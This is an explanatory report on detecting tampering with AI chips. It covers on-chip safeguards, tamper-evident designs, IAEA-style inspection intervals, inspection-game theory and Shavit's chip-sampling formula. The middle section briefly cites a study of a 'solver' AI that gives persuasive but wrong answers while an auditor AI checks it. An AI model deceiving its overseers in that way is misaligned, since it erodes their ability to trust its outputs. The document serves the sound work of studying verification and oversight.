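# Detecting tampering with AI chips: on-chip safeguards combined with inspections

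## What it means to detect tampering instead of preventing it

Tamper detection for AI chips is a proposed way to enforce rules on AI computing. Safeguards inside the chips report or limit how owners use them, and inspectors periodically check that nobody has altered the safeguards. The proposal includes inspections because engineers know of no safeguard that is sure to hold against a state that owns the chips and has a good laboratory. It should be easier to build a safeguard that only has to hold out until the next inspection, or show damage when inspectors check it.

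AI chips are processors specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks. The best known are the data-center graphics processors (GPUs) of the American company NVIDIA. Developers of the most advanced AI systems connect them in very large clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one such system that took more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips to train.

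Chips are attractive to regulators because they are physical. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but a supplier can withhold a chip, and there are few suppliers. NVIDIA leads in design, TSMC in Taiwan does most of the fabrication, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most important machines. As of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centers were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced, so rules on them could leave nearly all other computing alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power governable: it is detectable (large training runs draw a lot of electricity), excludable and quantifiable. Ansari also expects these advantages to shrink as developers learn to spread training over distant sites and more countries learn to make advanced chips.

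Rules of this kind already exist. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 operations, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. On-chip safeguards could give regulators an independent technical way to check the computing figures that companies report about themselves. Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on these figures without such a check.

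### What an on-chip safeguard does

An on-chip safeguard is a function built into an AI chip or its housing that reports or limits how the chip is used. The operator is the company or state that holds the chips and might tamper with them. The verifier is the regulator, rival state or international body that checks the operator's compliance.

Similar functions are common in other devices. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites the iPhone, which blocks unauthorized applications, and Google, which checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Most proposals for AI chips combine four elements.

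A **signing key** is a secret number stored in the chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public number can confirm which chip signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. The operator must not be able to read the key, because an operator who copies it into a second device can use that device to sign messages as if it were the first chip. For example, the second device could respond from the country where the chip is supposed to be while the chip itself is somewhere else.

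**Checked firmware** is low-level control software that the chip authenticates before running. On NVIDIA hardware, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends a small security processor the firmware's address, along with a hash (a short digital fingerprint of the code), a public key and a signature. The security processor authenticates and starts the first piece of firmware, which then loads the next. An operator therefore cannot simply install a version with the reporting switched off.

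**Remote attestation** is a digitally signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it runs. NVIDIA already offers an attestation service that lets customers confirm that a GPU is genuine and runs authentic firmware.

An **operating license** is a digital permission that a chip needs to keep working and that lapses unless the verifier or manufacturer renews it. In the version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter counts the chip's work, for example in clock cycles, and a throttle slows or stops the chip when the licensed amount runs out. The provider signs each license to prevent forgery. Each license also carries a number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one it used, so the operator can't reuse an old license. A device number ties the license to a single chip. James Petrie's design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) puts thousands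 of small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit checks for authorization, so an attacker gains little by disabling one. Petrie allots about 40,000 transistors to each circuit, which Ansari thinks leaves little room for defenses against physical attack.

### Resistant, evident, responsive

Most chip security protects a device's owner from outsiders, but here the owner is the suspect and can work on the device in a laboratory for as long as it likes. O'Gara and colleagues note that the tools for tampering are getting cheaper, including scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's circuits, and focused ion beams, which can alter them by adding or removing material. CNAS points out that makers of commercial safeguards do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

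Engineers have three broad ways to respond, and the terms for them are easy to confuse.

A *tamper-resistant* device takes great effort, time or money to alter. A bicycle lock is tamper-resistant. A thief with the right tool will get through it, but a better lock takes longer to break. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for protection that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat.

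A *tamper-evident* device shows signs of having been altered. For example, anyone can break the foil seal under the cap of a medicine bottle, but they can't put it back. Chip makers could similarly use packaging that shows whether anyone has taken the parts apart and reassembled them.

A *tamper-responsive* device reacts to the intrusion, like a cash box that sprays ink over the banknotes when a robber forces the lid. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes reactions for chips that range from deleting stored secrets (zeroization) to permanent self-destruction. One of the drastic methods that O'Gara and colleagues collect is a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip that ignites and destroys the circuits. An operator with thousands of expensive chips will want to know how often such a device goes off by mistake.

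One device can belong to more than one of these classes. Researchers have built enclosures with tiny random manufacturing differences, which circuitry inside measures to compute a secret key each time the device starts. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurement changes, so the key is wrong and the data inside stays encrypted. This works even if the intruder cut the power first.

Tamper evidence requires inspections because a seal, unlike a lock, is useful only if someone checks it.

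### The argument for settling for evidence

In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed introducing on-chip safeguards in stages. Firmware updates on exported chips would come first, with an early form of operating license. The next step would be tamper-evident chips, on which "attempts to tamper with the chips would leave indelible evidence". They wrote that this could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Later generations of chips would move toward full tamper-proofing, which would make inspections less necessary. Hardening and inspection are thus partial substitutes, so a verifier who can visit often can accept a less tamper-resistant chip. The plan also needs a record of who owns which chips, since inspectors cannot examine a chip they do not know about.

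CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop the necessary security in 18 months to 4 years, and that tamper evidence and tamper-proofing would be the hardest part. The report allows another 4 years before enough chips in use would have the safeguards, which Ansari adds to get a total of roughly 5.5 to 8 years. But in April 2026 Ansari reported that nobody had fabricated Petrie's off-switch or a rival design that puts the safeguard in a sealed enclosure, or tested either against physical attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a flaw in the chips' security features could mean replacing millions of chips.

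The level of security needed depends on the opponent, and CNAS distinguished three settings. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. In a *covertly adversarial* setting, they will spend substantial resources but still want to avoid discovery. In an *openly adversarial* setting, they will spend very heavily and don't care if they are discovered. A company under a domestic regulator might belong in the first setting, and a state that is considering breaking a treaty it has signed might belong in the second.

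Ansari sorts attackers by what they can do. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reporting duties will mostly attack the software, for instance by exploiting weak firmware checks, and existing techniques can in principle stop these attacks. Well-resourced groups outside government can also carry out some physical attacks, such as inferring a key from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, or disturbing its voltage as it checks a license. Nation states have laboratories that can open chips, probe them and rewire their circuits.

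Ansari argues that safeguards against companies and non-state groups need to make cheating more expensive than complying, while safeguards against states need to make it detectable by inspection, by cutting sample chips open to examine their cross-sections, or by finding discrepancies in a chip register. Ansari calls the standard for states "tamper-evident assurance" and models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material.

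Ansari thinks the lower standard is adequate because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time in a laboratory is economically implausible, even for a state. This argument is persuasive for attacks that must be repeated on every chip, but weaker where laboratory work on a few chips uncovers a flaw that software can then exploit on all the others. Ansari considers backdoors a more serious threat from states. A backdoor inserted during design, packaging or fabrication spreads through a whole production run, so an inspector who compares chips from that run will find no difference.

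A state's technical ability to tamper with chips does not determine how much it cares about looking compliant. A state with the best laboratory in the world may care a great deal or not at all, and tamper evidence restrains it only if it cares.

### The covert adversary

Cryptographers had already developed a theory of opponents who cheat but want to look honest. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell studied protocols that let parties who distrust each other compute a joint result, such as the outcome of an auction, without revealing their own inputs. Earlier protocols assumed either that participants follow the rules while trying to learn what they can, which is often too trusting, or that they may do anything, which made the protocols too slow for practical use. Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate model, the covert adversary, who may cheat in any way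 but does not want to be caught. Their examples included companies and diplomats, for whom exposure means embarrassment and a damaged reputation.

They guarantee that if a party attempts to cheat, the honest parties will detect it with probability at least ε, the deterrence factor, which lies above 0 and can be as high as 1. In their basic protocol, one side prepares two scrambled copies of a computation and the other side picks one at random to open and check. Someone who has rigged one copy escapes half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε rises to 9/10. They stress that the guarantee "does not preclude successful cheating", and a cheater who escapes detection gets everything it wanted.

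They also make the detection rate conditional on cheating, because an adversary that cheats in only 1% of runs cannot be caught in more than 1% of all runs, however good the checks are. For chips, the relevant figure is the chance of catching an operator that does tamper, which a long series of clean inspections does not measure.

This changes an old rule of security, that the defender must win every time and the attacker only once. The rule holds when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. If each attempt to defeat a safeguard has a 10% chance of success, an attacker that can keep trying has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. But if the attacker must stay hidden and each attempt carries an independent 20% risk of discovery, the chance of being discovered at least once in ten attempts is 89%. The 2026 working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted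 chips* applies this reasoning to AI agreements between rival states. A covert adversary must avoid detection every time, so the verifier can add imperfect checks until cheating is no longer worth the risk.

The numbers somewhat overstate the verifier's chance of detecting tampering, because attempts are not independent. According to the same draft, an operator can rehearse in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the attacks that prove reliable. The operator would still have to get past every layer at once when attacking the real system.

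None of this deters an operator that does not mind being caught. Aumann and Lindell expected players to weigh the risk of exposure against the gain, and a state that sees a chance at a decisive military advantage may decide that the gain is larger. Some operators need to look compliant only for a while. CNAS describes a smuggler who ordered 2,400 AI chips through a shell company in Malaysia, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Against an openly adversarial operator, tamper resistance can still cause delay and detection can still give warning.

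### Four conditions

Even against a covert operator, detection can substitute for prevention only if tampering leaves a trace, someone checks for it in time, others believe the finding, and consequences follow.

The best-known argument for relying on physical traces of tampering is Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Shavit accepted that an operator with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation, but argued that most hardware attacks do damage that is nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip has tamper-evident packaging. An attack that exploits a software flaw, or one that reads a key from the chip's power use, may still leave no physical mark.

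To be in time, an inspection must happen before the operator has got what it wanted from the altered chips. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), suggested that inspectors name a random sample of chips by their identifiers, often at short notice, and that the operator then produce those chips for examination. Cameras could watch the rest. Electronic checks can reduce the number of visits. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concluded that the best way to verify chip locations would probably combine remote signals with a small number of physical inspections.

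Convincing others that tampering occurred is harder than detecting a failed check. The failure may also come from a software bug or a stray cosmic ray, and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that an operator who can plausibly blame a malfunction has less to fear. Yet a verifier that treated every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cryptographers faced a related problem in the original covert model, where an honest party that catches a cheater cannot prove it to anyone else, as *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) explains. In 2012, Asharov and Orlandi extended the model to give the honest party a proof that any outsider can check. A broken seal provides no such proof, because the operator can always say that the inspector broke it.

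Aumann and Lindell could assume that getting caught would hurt a cheater, because a player who cheats at an online game may be thrown out of it, but states have no equivalent authority over them. If the chips need an operating license, the verifier can respond directly by not renewing it. This will not affect an operator that has already disabled the license check, so any penalty would then have to come from other governments.

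## Nuclear safeguards: setting inspection intervals and deterring diversion

The IAEA has already had to decide what counts as detecting a violation in time for nuclear material. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty may use uranium and plutonium for peaceful purposes, mainly in power reactors. IAEA inspectors cannot stop a government from taking this material out of its own buildings to make weapons, so the standard safeguards agreement aims for "timely detection" of such a diversion and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection".

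The agreement did not define "timely". Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, recounts that an advisory group of technical experts spent several years on the definition and proposed figures in 1977. The agency accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements, and later put them into its *Safeguards Glossary*.

### How the IAEA sets the interval

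The IAEA starts from the amount of material that matters. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacturing. The *conversion time* is how long the state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon. The *timeliness goal* is the target time for detecting a diversion. In the 2001 edition of the glossary, the IAEA gives these values:

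| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | same | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | same | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

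If an operator removes material just after an inspection, inspectors can't notice until the next one, so the inspection interval is the longest head start the operator can get. A state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in little more than a week, so inspectors have to check it often. Low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel, must be enriched much further before it can be used in a weapon. That takes months, so inspectors can check it less often.

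The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. The IAEA assumes that the state has already built the facilities it needs, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and made and tested every non-nuclear part of the weapon, so the conversion times cover only the last step. A verifier of AI chips who did the same would assume that the operator had already perfected its attack on spare chips, and would count only the time needed to apply it to the chips under inspection.

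Cochran thinks the estimate for metal is realistic, because in 1945 Los Alamos needed nine days or less to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. But he finds it puzzling that the goal for the same material is a month, several times longer. He also argues that both periods are far too short for diplomacy, since within a month the IAEA's staff could not even write their report and have its governing board pass it to the UN Security Council. He adds that inspectors came less often than the goals required, because the agency lacked resources and member states resisted.

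His objection applies equally to chips. If the inspection interval equals the time needed to tamper with a chip, inspectors will at best discover the violation at the moment it succeeds. To stop the operator, the verifier has to shorten the interval by the time needed to confirm the finding and act on it.

The intervals also depend on the state. In 2001 the IAEA already allowed longer intervals where it had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The 2022 edition describes a planning method that considers the state as a whole. Analysts work out the plausible routes by which the state could obtain a significant quantity, how long each step would take, and which inspections would reveal it. They consider only what the state is technically able to do, not what it intends. A chip verifier could similarly visit more often where the operator has a laboratory that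 can open and rewire chips.

### How sure an inspection has to be

Inspectors rarely check everything, so the IAEA also sets target detection probabilities. The 2001 edition uses 90% for a high level of checking and 20% for a low one, and the 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%. These figures determine how many items inspectors select. The actual chance of detecting a diversion can be lower, because the inspector must both select a falsified item and recognize it as false. For example, if inspectors have a 90% chance of selecting the one falsified container in a store, and their instrument identifies it as false 80% of the time, the detection probability is 72%. The IAEA calls the 80% figure the identification probability, which corresponds to inspection sensitivity for chips.

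The agency also limits false alarms, in which a statistical test indicates missing material when none is missing. The 2001 edition sets the acceptable probability of a false alarm at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example. If inspectors run 100 independent tests on honest operators, they should expect about five false alarms at the 5% level and one at the 1% level, each of which must be investigated.

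The IAEA lists seals that are missing or show signs of tampering as possible *anomalies*, which inspectors have to resolve. Staff sometimes break a seal by accident or in an emergency. Inspectors can usually resolve the anomaly by measuring the material behind the seal. If all the plutonium is still in the container, the operator has not diverted it, whatever happened to the seal.

### A game between inspector and operator

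Whether a 90% or 20% chance of detection is enough to deter an operator depends on what the operator stands to gain and lose, which these figures don't show. Mathematicians began to study the question during the Cold War. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over time, or over a series of suspicious events such as earth tremors that might be nuclear tests. Michael Maschler extended the work in 1966, and specialists in nuclear safeguards later adapted it to the IAEA's problems. *Inspection games in arms control*, by Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), describes the aim as finding the best inspection scheme, ideally one that induces the other side to obey the rules.

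In an inspection game, the operator knows how the inspector works and chooses when and where to cheat, whereas the factory defects that quality control looks for occur at random.

In the simplest version, the operator either complies or cheats, and the inspector either inspects or does not. The operator gets 0 for complying and G for cheating if the inspector does not inspect. If the inspector inspects, they find the violation and stop it. Other states then punish the operator with probability r, in which case it loses B. If they do not punish it, the operator gets 0.

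Write p for the probability of an inspection. An operator that cheats can expect

(1 − p)G − prB

and this is no better than complying when

p ≥ G / (G + rB).

Suppose the operator gains 10 from a successful violation and loses 90 if punished. If punishment is certain to follow detection, the inspector needs to inspect only 10% of the time. If only one detection in ten leads to punishment, the required rate rises to 53%. The formula also assumes that an inspector always recognizes a violation. If inspectors recognize only half of violations, the required rates double to 20% and 105%, and in the second case even constant inspection would not deter the operator.

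The assumption that an inspection stops the violation and takes away the gain is important, and it may be wrong. Suppose instead that an operator that goes unpunished keeps everything it gained by cheating. The condition then becomes p ≥ G / (r(G + B)), and the required inspection rate rises much faster as punishment becomes less likely:

| Chance that punishment follows detection | Inspection rate needed if detection stops the violation | Inspection rate needed if an unpunished operator keeps its gain |
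|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 18% | 20% |
| 20% | 36% | 50% |
| 10% | 53% | 100% |
| 5% | 69% | impossible |

More inspections can therefore make up for weak enforcement only to a point. The state's expected gain from a violation matters just as much. If a state expects a decisive military advantage worth 1,000 on the same scale, the inspector must inspect 92% of the time, even when detection ends the violation and punishment is certain. Later cases, including North Korea and Iran, give some idea of how often punishment has followed in practice.

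### Why heavier penalties may not reduce cheating

So far we have assumed that the inspector has no interests of their own. But inspections cost money, and an inspector who is sure that everyone complies would rather save the money. If they stop inspecting, the operator will start to cheat, which makes inspections worthwhile again, so neither side can settle on a fixed choice.

In game theory, a *mixed equilibrium* is one in which both sides choose at random and neither can do better by changing its probabilities. Suppose the inspector loses 1 point by inspecting and 20 points by missing a violation. If the operator cheats 5% of the time, the inspector loses 1 point on average whether they inspect or not, so they have no reason to prefer either. The operator likewise has no reason to prefer cheating or complying when the inspector inspects 10% of the time, as calculated above. These two rates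 together form the equilibrium.

If the penalty doubles from 90 to 180, the inspection rate that leaves the operator undecided falls to about 5%. But the rate of cheating is still 5%, because it depends only on the inspector's costs, which have not changed. The heavier penalty therefore leads to fewer inspections without preventing any violations, so slightly more violations succeed.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, find the same pattern in a game between two AI models. A "solver" may give a persuasive but wrong answer, and an "auditor" may check it. In equilibrium, the solver's incentives determine how often the auditor checks, while the auditor's incentives determine how often the solver misbehaves. The auditor is also penalized for false alarms, and a larger penalty makes auditing less attractive and raises the equilibrium rate of misbehavior.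 They add that the equilibrium is in general not stable, so two sides that adjust gradually may never reach it.

In this model, cheaper inspections reduce cheating, but heavier penalties do not. Halving the cost of an inspection halves the equilibrium rate of cheating, from 5% to 2.5%. For chips, this is a reason to spend on quick, reliable ways to examine them and to keep the cost of false alarms down.

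### Committing to a plan in advance

The result about penalties assumes that the inspector decides each time whether an inspection is worth the money. Maschler considered an inspector who instead announces a probability of inspecting and commits to it, perhaps using a roulette wheel or another random device that both sides can check. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) extends this approach, called *inspector leadership*, to operators that may cheat several times.

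The inspector commits to almost the same inspection rate as in the mixed equilibrium, but the operator now complies. In the example, the inspector could announce a rate of 11%, just above the 10% at which the operator is undecided. Cheating would then bring an expected loss of 1, so a rational operator stops cheating. The inspector's expected cost falls from 1 to 0.11, since they pay for an inspection 11% of the time and suffer no violations. Heavier penalties are now useful because they lower the rate the inspector has to announce.

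A promised inspection rate is hard to sustain. Once the operator complies, inspections find nothing, and whoever pays for them will be tempted to cut back. An operator that expects this has less reason to comply. The IAEA is partly protected because states agree on inspection frequencies and fund them, so inspectors do not weigh the cost of each visit. But Cochran describes inspections that are less frequent than the goals require, which shows that a published target is not a binding commitment. An agreement on AI chips would need to fix the inspection rate and secure the funding before years of clean results make inspections look unnecessary.

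### Spreading inspections over time

Von Stengel shows that when the inspector has a fixed number of visits and the operator can count them, the operator complies only while inspections remain and cheats freely after the last one. This holds even under inspector leadership.

The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. An inspector who always comes in the same period leaves the other unguarded. If the operator gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 when caught, the inspector's best plan is to come in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. The second period gets more weight because, after an early visit, the operator knows that a violation in the second period will go uninspected. Even against this plan, the operator can expect to gain 1/3.

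Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspections instead of a fixed number. If the inspector decides at random in each period whether to inspect, regardless of past visits, the operator never learns that the last inspection is over. The IAEA already carries out some inspections at random times and with little or no notice.

*Inspection Games over Time*, by Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), works through a practical case that resembles a search for damaged seals on chips. Used fuel from European reactors sits in sealed casks. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements, and each element contains about one significant quantity of plutonium, so the operator would have to break only one seal. Inspectors check the whole store at the end of the year and can make up to three additional visits, one every three months. Avenhaus and Krieger calculate how many seals the inspectors must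 check to discover a broken one after six months on average, if there are 100 casks and both sides choose their timing in advance:

| Additional visits per year | Seals checked per visit | Seals checked in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 84 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 |
| 3 | 46 | 138 |

One thorough visit takes the least work and saves travel. But checking 84 seals at five minutes each takes seven hours, and a one-day visit leaves only two or three hours for the task, so overnight stays could change the comparison. Even if the inspectors check every seal, a single additional visit leaves an average delay of 5.5 months. They have to visit more often to reduce it to 4.5 months.

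Random timing helps only a little here. To achieve the 5.5 months, the inspectors make their one perfect visit after three, six or nine months, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. If they always came after six months, an operator could get a head start of six months, only two weeks longer. Random timing helps more when the operator needs an uninterrupted period of a certain length and could fit it between two scheduled visits.

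The same model gives a condition for deterrence that uses time instead of probability. Suppose the operator gains a fixed amount for every month that its violation goes unnoticed and incurs a penalty when inspectors discover it. It will comply if the penalty is greater than its gain over the average delay before discovery. With one perfect additional visit, the penalty has to exceed the gain from 5.5 months of undetected cheating.

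All these calculations need figures for the operator's gains and losses, which Avenhaus and Krieger concede analysts can estimate only very roughly, if at all. In several of their games, including this one, the inspector's best schedule against an operator that is certain to cheat is also a best schedule against one that the penalty deters. The inspector can therefore use it without knowing which kind of operator they face, but still cannot tell whether the inspections deter anyone. Avenhaus and Krieger report that IAEA administrators wanted to set inspection effort using a technical measure, the probability of detection, even for states with different incentives. The American statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

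### Where chips resemble nuclear material

Chips are in one respect easier to track than plutonium, because they are separate units with serial numbers. A plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel handles it in bulk, and no measurement is exact. Cochran estimates that the operator of a pilot plant that processes 80 tonnes of fuel a year will be unable to account for 0.5 to 1% of its plutonium, which is up to one significant quantity. In a plant ten times as large, the operator could remove a significant quantity in about a month, and inspectors could not distinguish the loss from measurement error. Inspectors can check whether a particular chip is present. Serial numbers also make it harder to borrow items from another site for an inspection, which the IAEA has to plan for with nuclear material.

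Few companies make advanced chips, so a verifier could compare what operators declare with the makers' production and sales records. This would help avoid a serious weakness of early nuclear safeguards. As Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recounts, the IAEA focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq nearly developed a weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems since, although they have faced few known attempts at serious violations. He also estimates that inspecting chips in data centers would cost about as much as states already accept for nuclear inspections, or less.

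### Where they differ

If a seal on stored plutonium is broken, inspectors can measure the plutonium and check it against the accounts to see whether any is missing. If a seal on AI chips is broken, counting the chips isn't enough, because an operator can alter a chip's firmware or circuits without removing it. Inspectors have to establish whether the chips still work as their maker intended.

The nearest nuclear equivalent is an enrichment plant whose operator secretly makes weapon-grade uranium with declared equipment. Inspectors can wipe surfaces in the plant and analyze the particles, because some uranium almost always escapes. According to an expert review that Cochran quotes, this method, which the IAEA introduced in the mid-1990s, dramatically improved the agency's ability to detect such production. A forbidden computation leaves no comparable particles, so chip designers would have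 to build in a trace, such as a seal or a permanent record.

Tampering must also leave evidence that lasts until the next inspection. When the IAEA calculates its chance of discovering misuse, it considers both how often inspectors visit and how long the evidence remains detectable. Plutonium remains missing until someone returns it, and a well-made seal stays broken, but an operator that has altered only the software may be able to restore the original version before the inspector arrives.

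Chips also remain useful after a violation. The operator can use them for a forbidden training run, return them to permitted work, and keep the trained AI model as a file that can be copied and hidden. Even if inspectors discover the violation, they may be unable to take away what the operator gained. In that case, the right-hand column of the earlier table is more realistic, and deterrence depends heavily on punishment.

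Finally, chips have no natural equivalent of 8 kilograms of plutonium or of a fixed conversion time. Half as many chips can do about the same amount of computing if they run for twice as long, whereas half a significant quantity of plutonium does not become enough for a bomb if the state keeps it for longer. A verifier therefore has to choose the number of chips and the inspection interval together, as Shavit did when he calculated how many chips inspectors would have to sample. The figures would also need regular revision because, as Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock*, growing stocks of computing power shorten the response window.

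## Shavit's 2023 proposal: how many chips inspectors must sample

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine to discover a forbidden training run. He wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on training large AI models, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain training data, and to check that other governments did the same. Permitted and forbidden runs use the same chips, so inspectors need a record of what each chip has done and evidence that nobody has falsified it.

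### How the design works

Training adjusts a neural network's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large network has too many weights to fit on one chip, so each chip holds some of them in its memory. In Shavit's design, the firmware interrupts the chip at random times, about once every ten days in his examples, copies these weights to the operator's storage, and computes a hash of this *snapshot*. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The times must be random because an operator who knew them could load harmless weights just beforehand.

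The hash protects the operator's trade secrets because it doesn't reveal the model, but it also doesn't show whether the training followed the rules. Operators must therefore keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. If inspectors find a hash, the operator must produce a transcript that leads to the same weights. Both sides then check the transcript by repeating short segments of the training on an isolated computer cluster they both trust and comparing the results. This check is the least developed part of the design. Researchers had already fooled earlier checks of this kind with fake transcripts, and Shavit left the search for a secure method to future work.

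The verifier also needs a registry of all chips and their owners. Shavit would start the registry at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips, so an international group of governments could monitor their production lines. If chips went missing on their way to a data center, whoever had them last would be responsible. The registry would list the final owner, and would also have to record later sales and damaged chips.

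Inspectors choose a random sample of chips from the registry. They can visit the data center or have the operator send the chips to a neutral site, which may suit operators who don't want inspectors in their buildings. For each chip, they confirm the serial number, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering with the logging. Checking the serial number also tests the registry, because it shows whether the operator still has the chip.

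Chips could instead send all their hashes remotely, and Shavit thinks this might be enough to deter most operators. He adds physical inspections because a state with a good laboratory could fake the reports. Even with inspections, an operator could run old firmware that keeps no log and install the correct version shortly before a visit. Shavit therefore suggests that chips also confirm remotely, at an earlier date, that they have the new firmware.

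### The sample-size formula

A large training run uses many chips, and inspectors only have to find one of them. The number they must examine depends on these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Shavit's examples |
|---|---|---|
| s | chips to examine in each inspection interval | the result |
| p | required detection probability | 90% |
| H | size of the run, in operations | varies |
| a | operations one chip can perform per day | 8.64 × 10^19 (an H100) |
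| T | length of the run, in days | 30 |
| Tm | inspection interval, in days | 30 |
| C | chips the operator owns | varies |
| f | average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

The run needs at least H/(aT) chips, and dividing by C gives the share of the operator's chips that take part. A chip that took part is only incriminating if it has logged a snapshot. The chance that it has logged at least one during an inspection interval is 1 − e^(−f·Tm). The chance that a randomly chosen chip provides evidence is therefore

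x = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)).

The chance that s chips all fail to provide evidence is (1 − x)^s. If the run lasts for several inspection intervals, inspectors get several chances to find it and can examine fewer chips each time. Solving for s gives

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)] × (Tm / T).

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 115,000 H100-days, where an H100-day is the work that one H100 can do in a day. To finish in 30 days, the operator needs about 3,800 chips. If it owns 100,000, that is 3.8% of them. About 95% of the chips involved will have logged a snapshot, so x is 3.6%. After 62 chips, the chance that inspectors have found nothing falls to 10%. They therefore have to examine about 62 chips a month. Shavit's table gives 771 a year, which is very close. It also covers much smaller and larger runs:

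| Training run | H100-days | Samples per year from 100,000 chips | Samples per year from 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3,640 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM (2022) | 29,600 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model with 280 billion weights | 115,000 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model with 1 trillion weights | 1.47 million | 60 | 6,020 |
| Projected model with 10 trillion weights | 150 million | not possible in 30 days | 58 |

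If an operator has 100 times as many chips, inspectors have to examine about 100 times as many to find the same run, because its chips are a smaller share of the total. Larger runs are easier to find because they use more chips.

The formula guarantees detection only for runs that are at least twice the legal limit. A snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped in time. Inspectors can use only snapshots from the part of the run above the limit, and H is the size of that part. A verifier that wants to discover a violation before the run reaches the limit can set H to a fraction of the limit and examine chips continuously.

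Operators might try to escape detection by using fewer chips for longer. In the example, 380 chips could do the same work in 300 days. Inspectors would then have only a 20% chance of finding one of these chips each month, but over the ten months their chance would still be almost 90%. Shavit found that stretching a run by up to 100 times lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time doesn't help either, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips, and inspectors are more likely to find one.

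Shavit also estimated how many inspections the whole world would need. He assumed a future stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its completion, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000 a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

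Shavit guesses that each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day. That seems reasonable if inspectors only read the logs and look at the packaging. It would be much harder if they had to cut chips open, as Ansari proposes for checks on states, which would also destroy the chips. Destroying 232,000 chips a year would cost $5.8 billion at about $25,000 per H100, the price in Epoch AI's sales data.

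### When inspectors fail to recognize tampering

A simpler version of the formula applies to any kind of tampering. Let q be the share of chips that the operator has altered and d the inspection sensitivity, the chance that an inspector who examines an altered chip recognizes the tampering. Each randomly chosen chip then reveals the tampering with probability qd. The chance that s chips all fail to reveal it is (1 − qd)^s, so the detection probability is

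1 − (1 − qd)^s.

If the operator has altered 1% of its chips, the results are:

| Inspection sensitivity (d) | Chance of detection with 300 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | about 300 |
| 50% | 78% | about 600 |
| 10% | 26% | about 3,000 |

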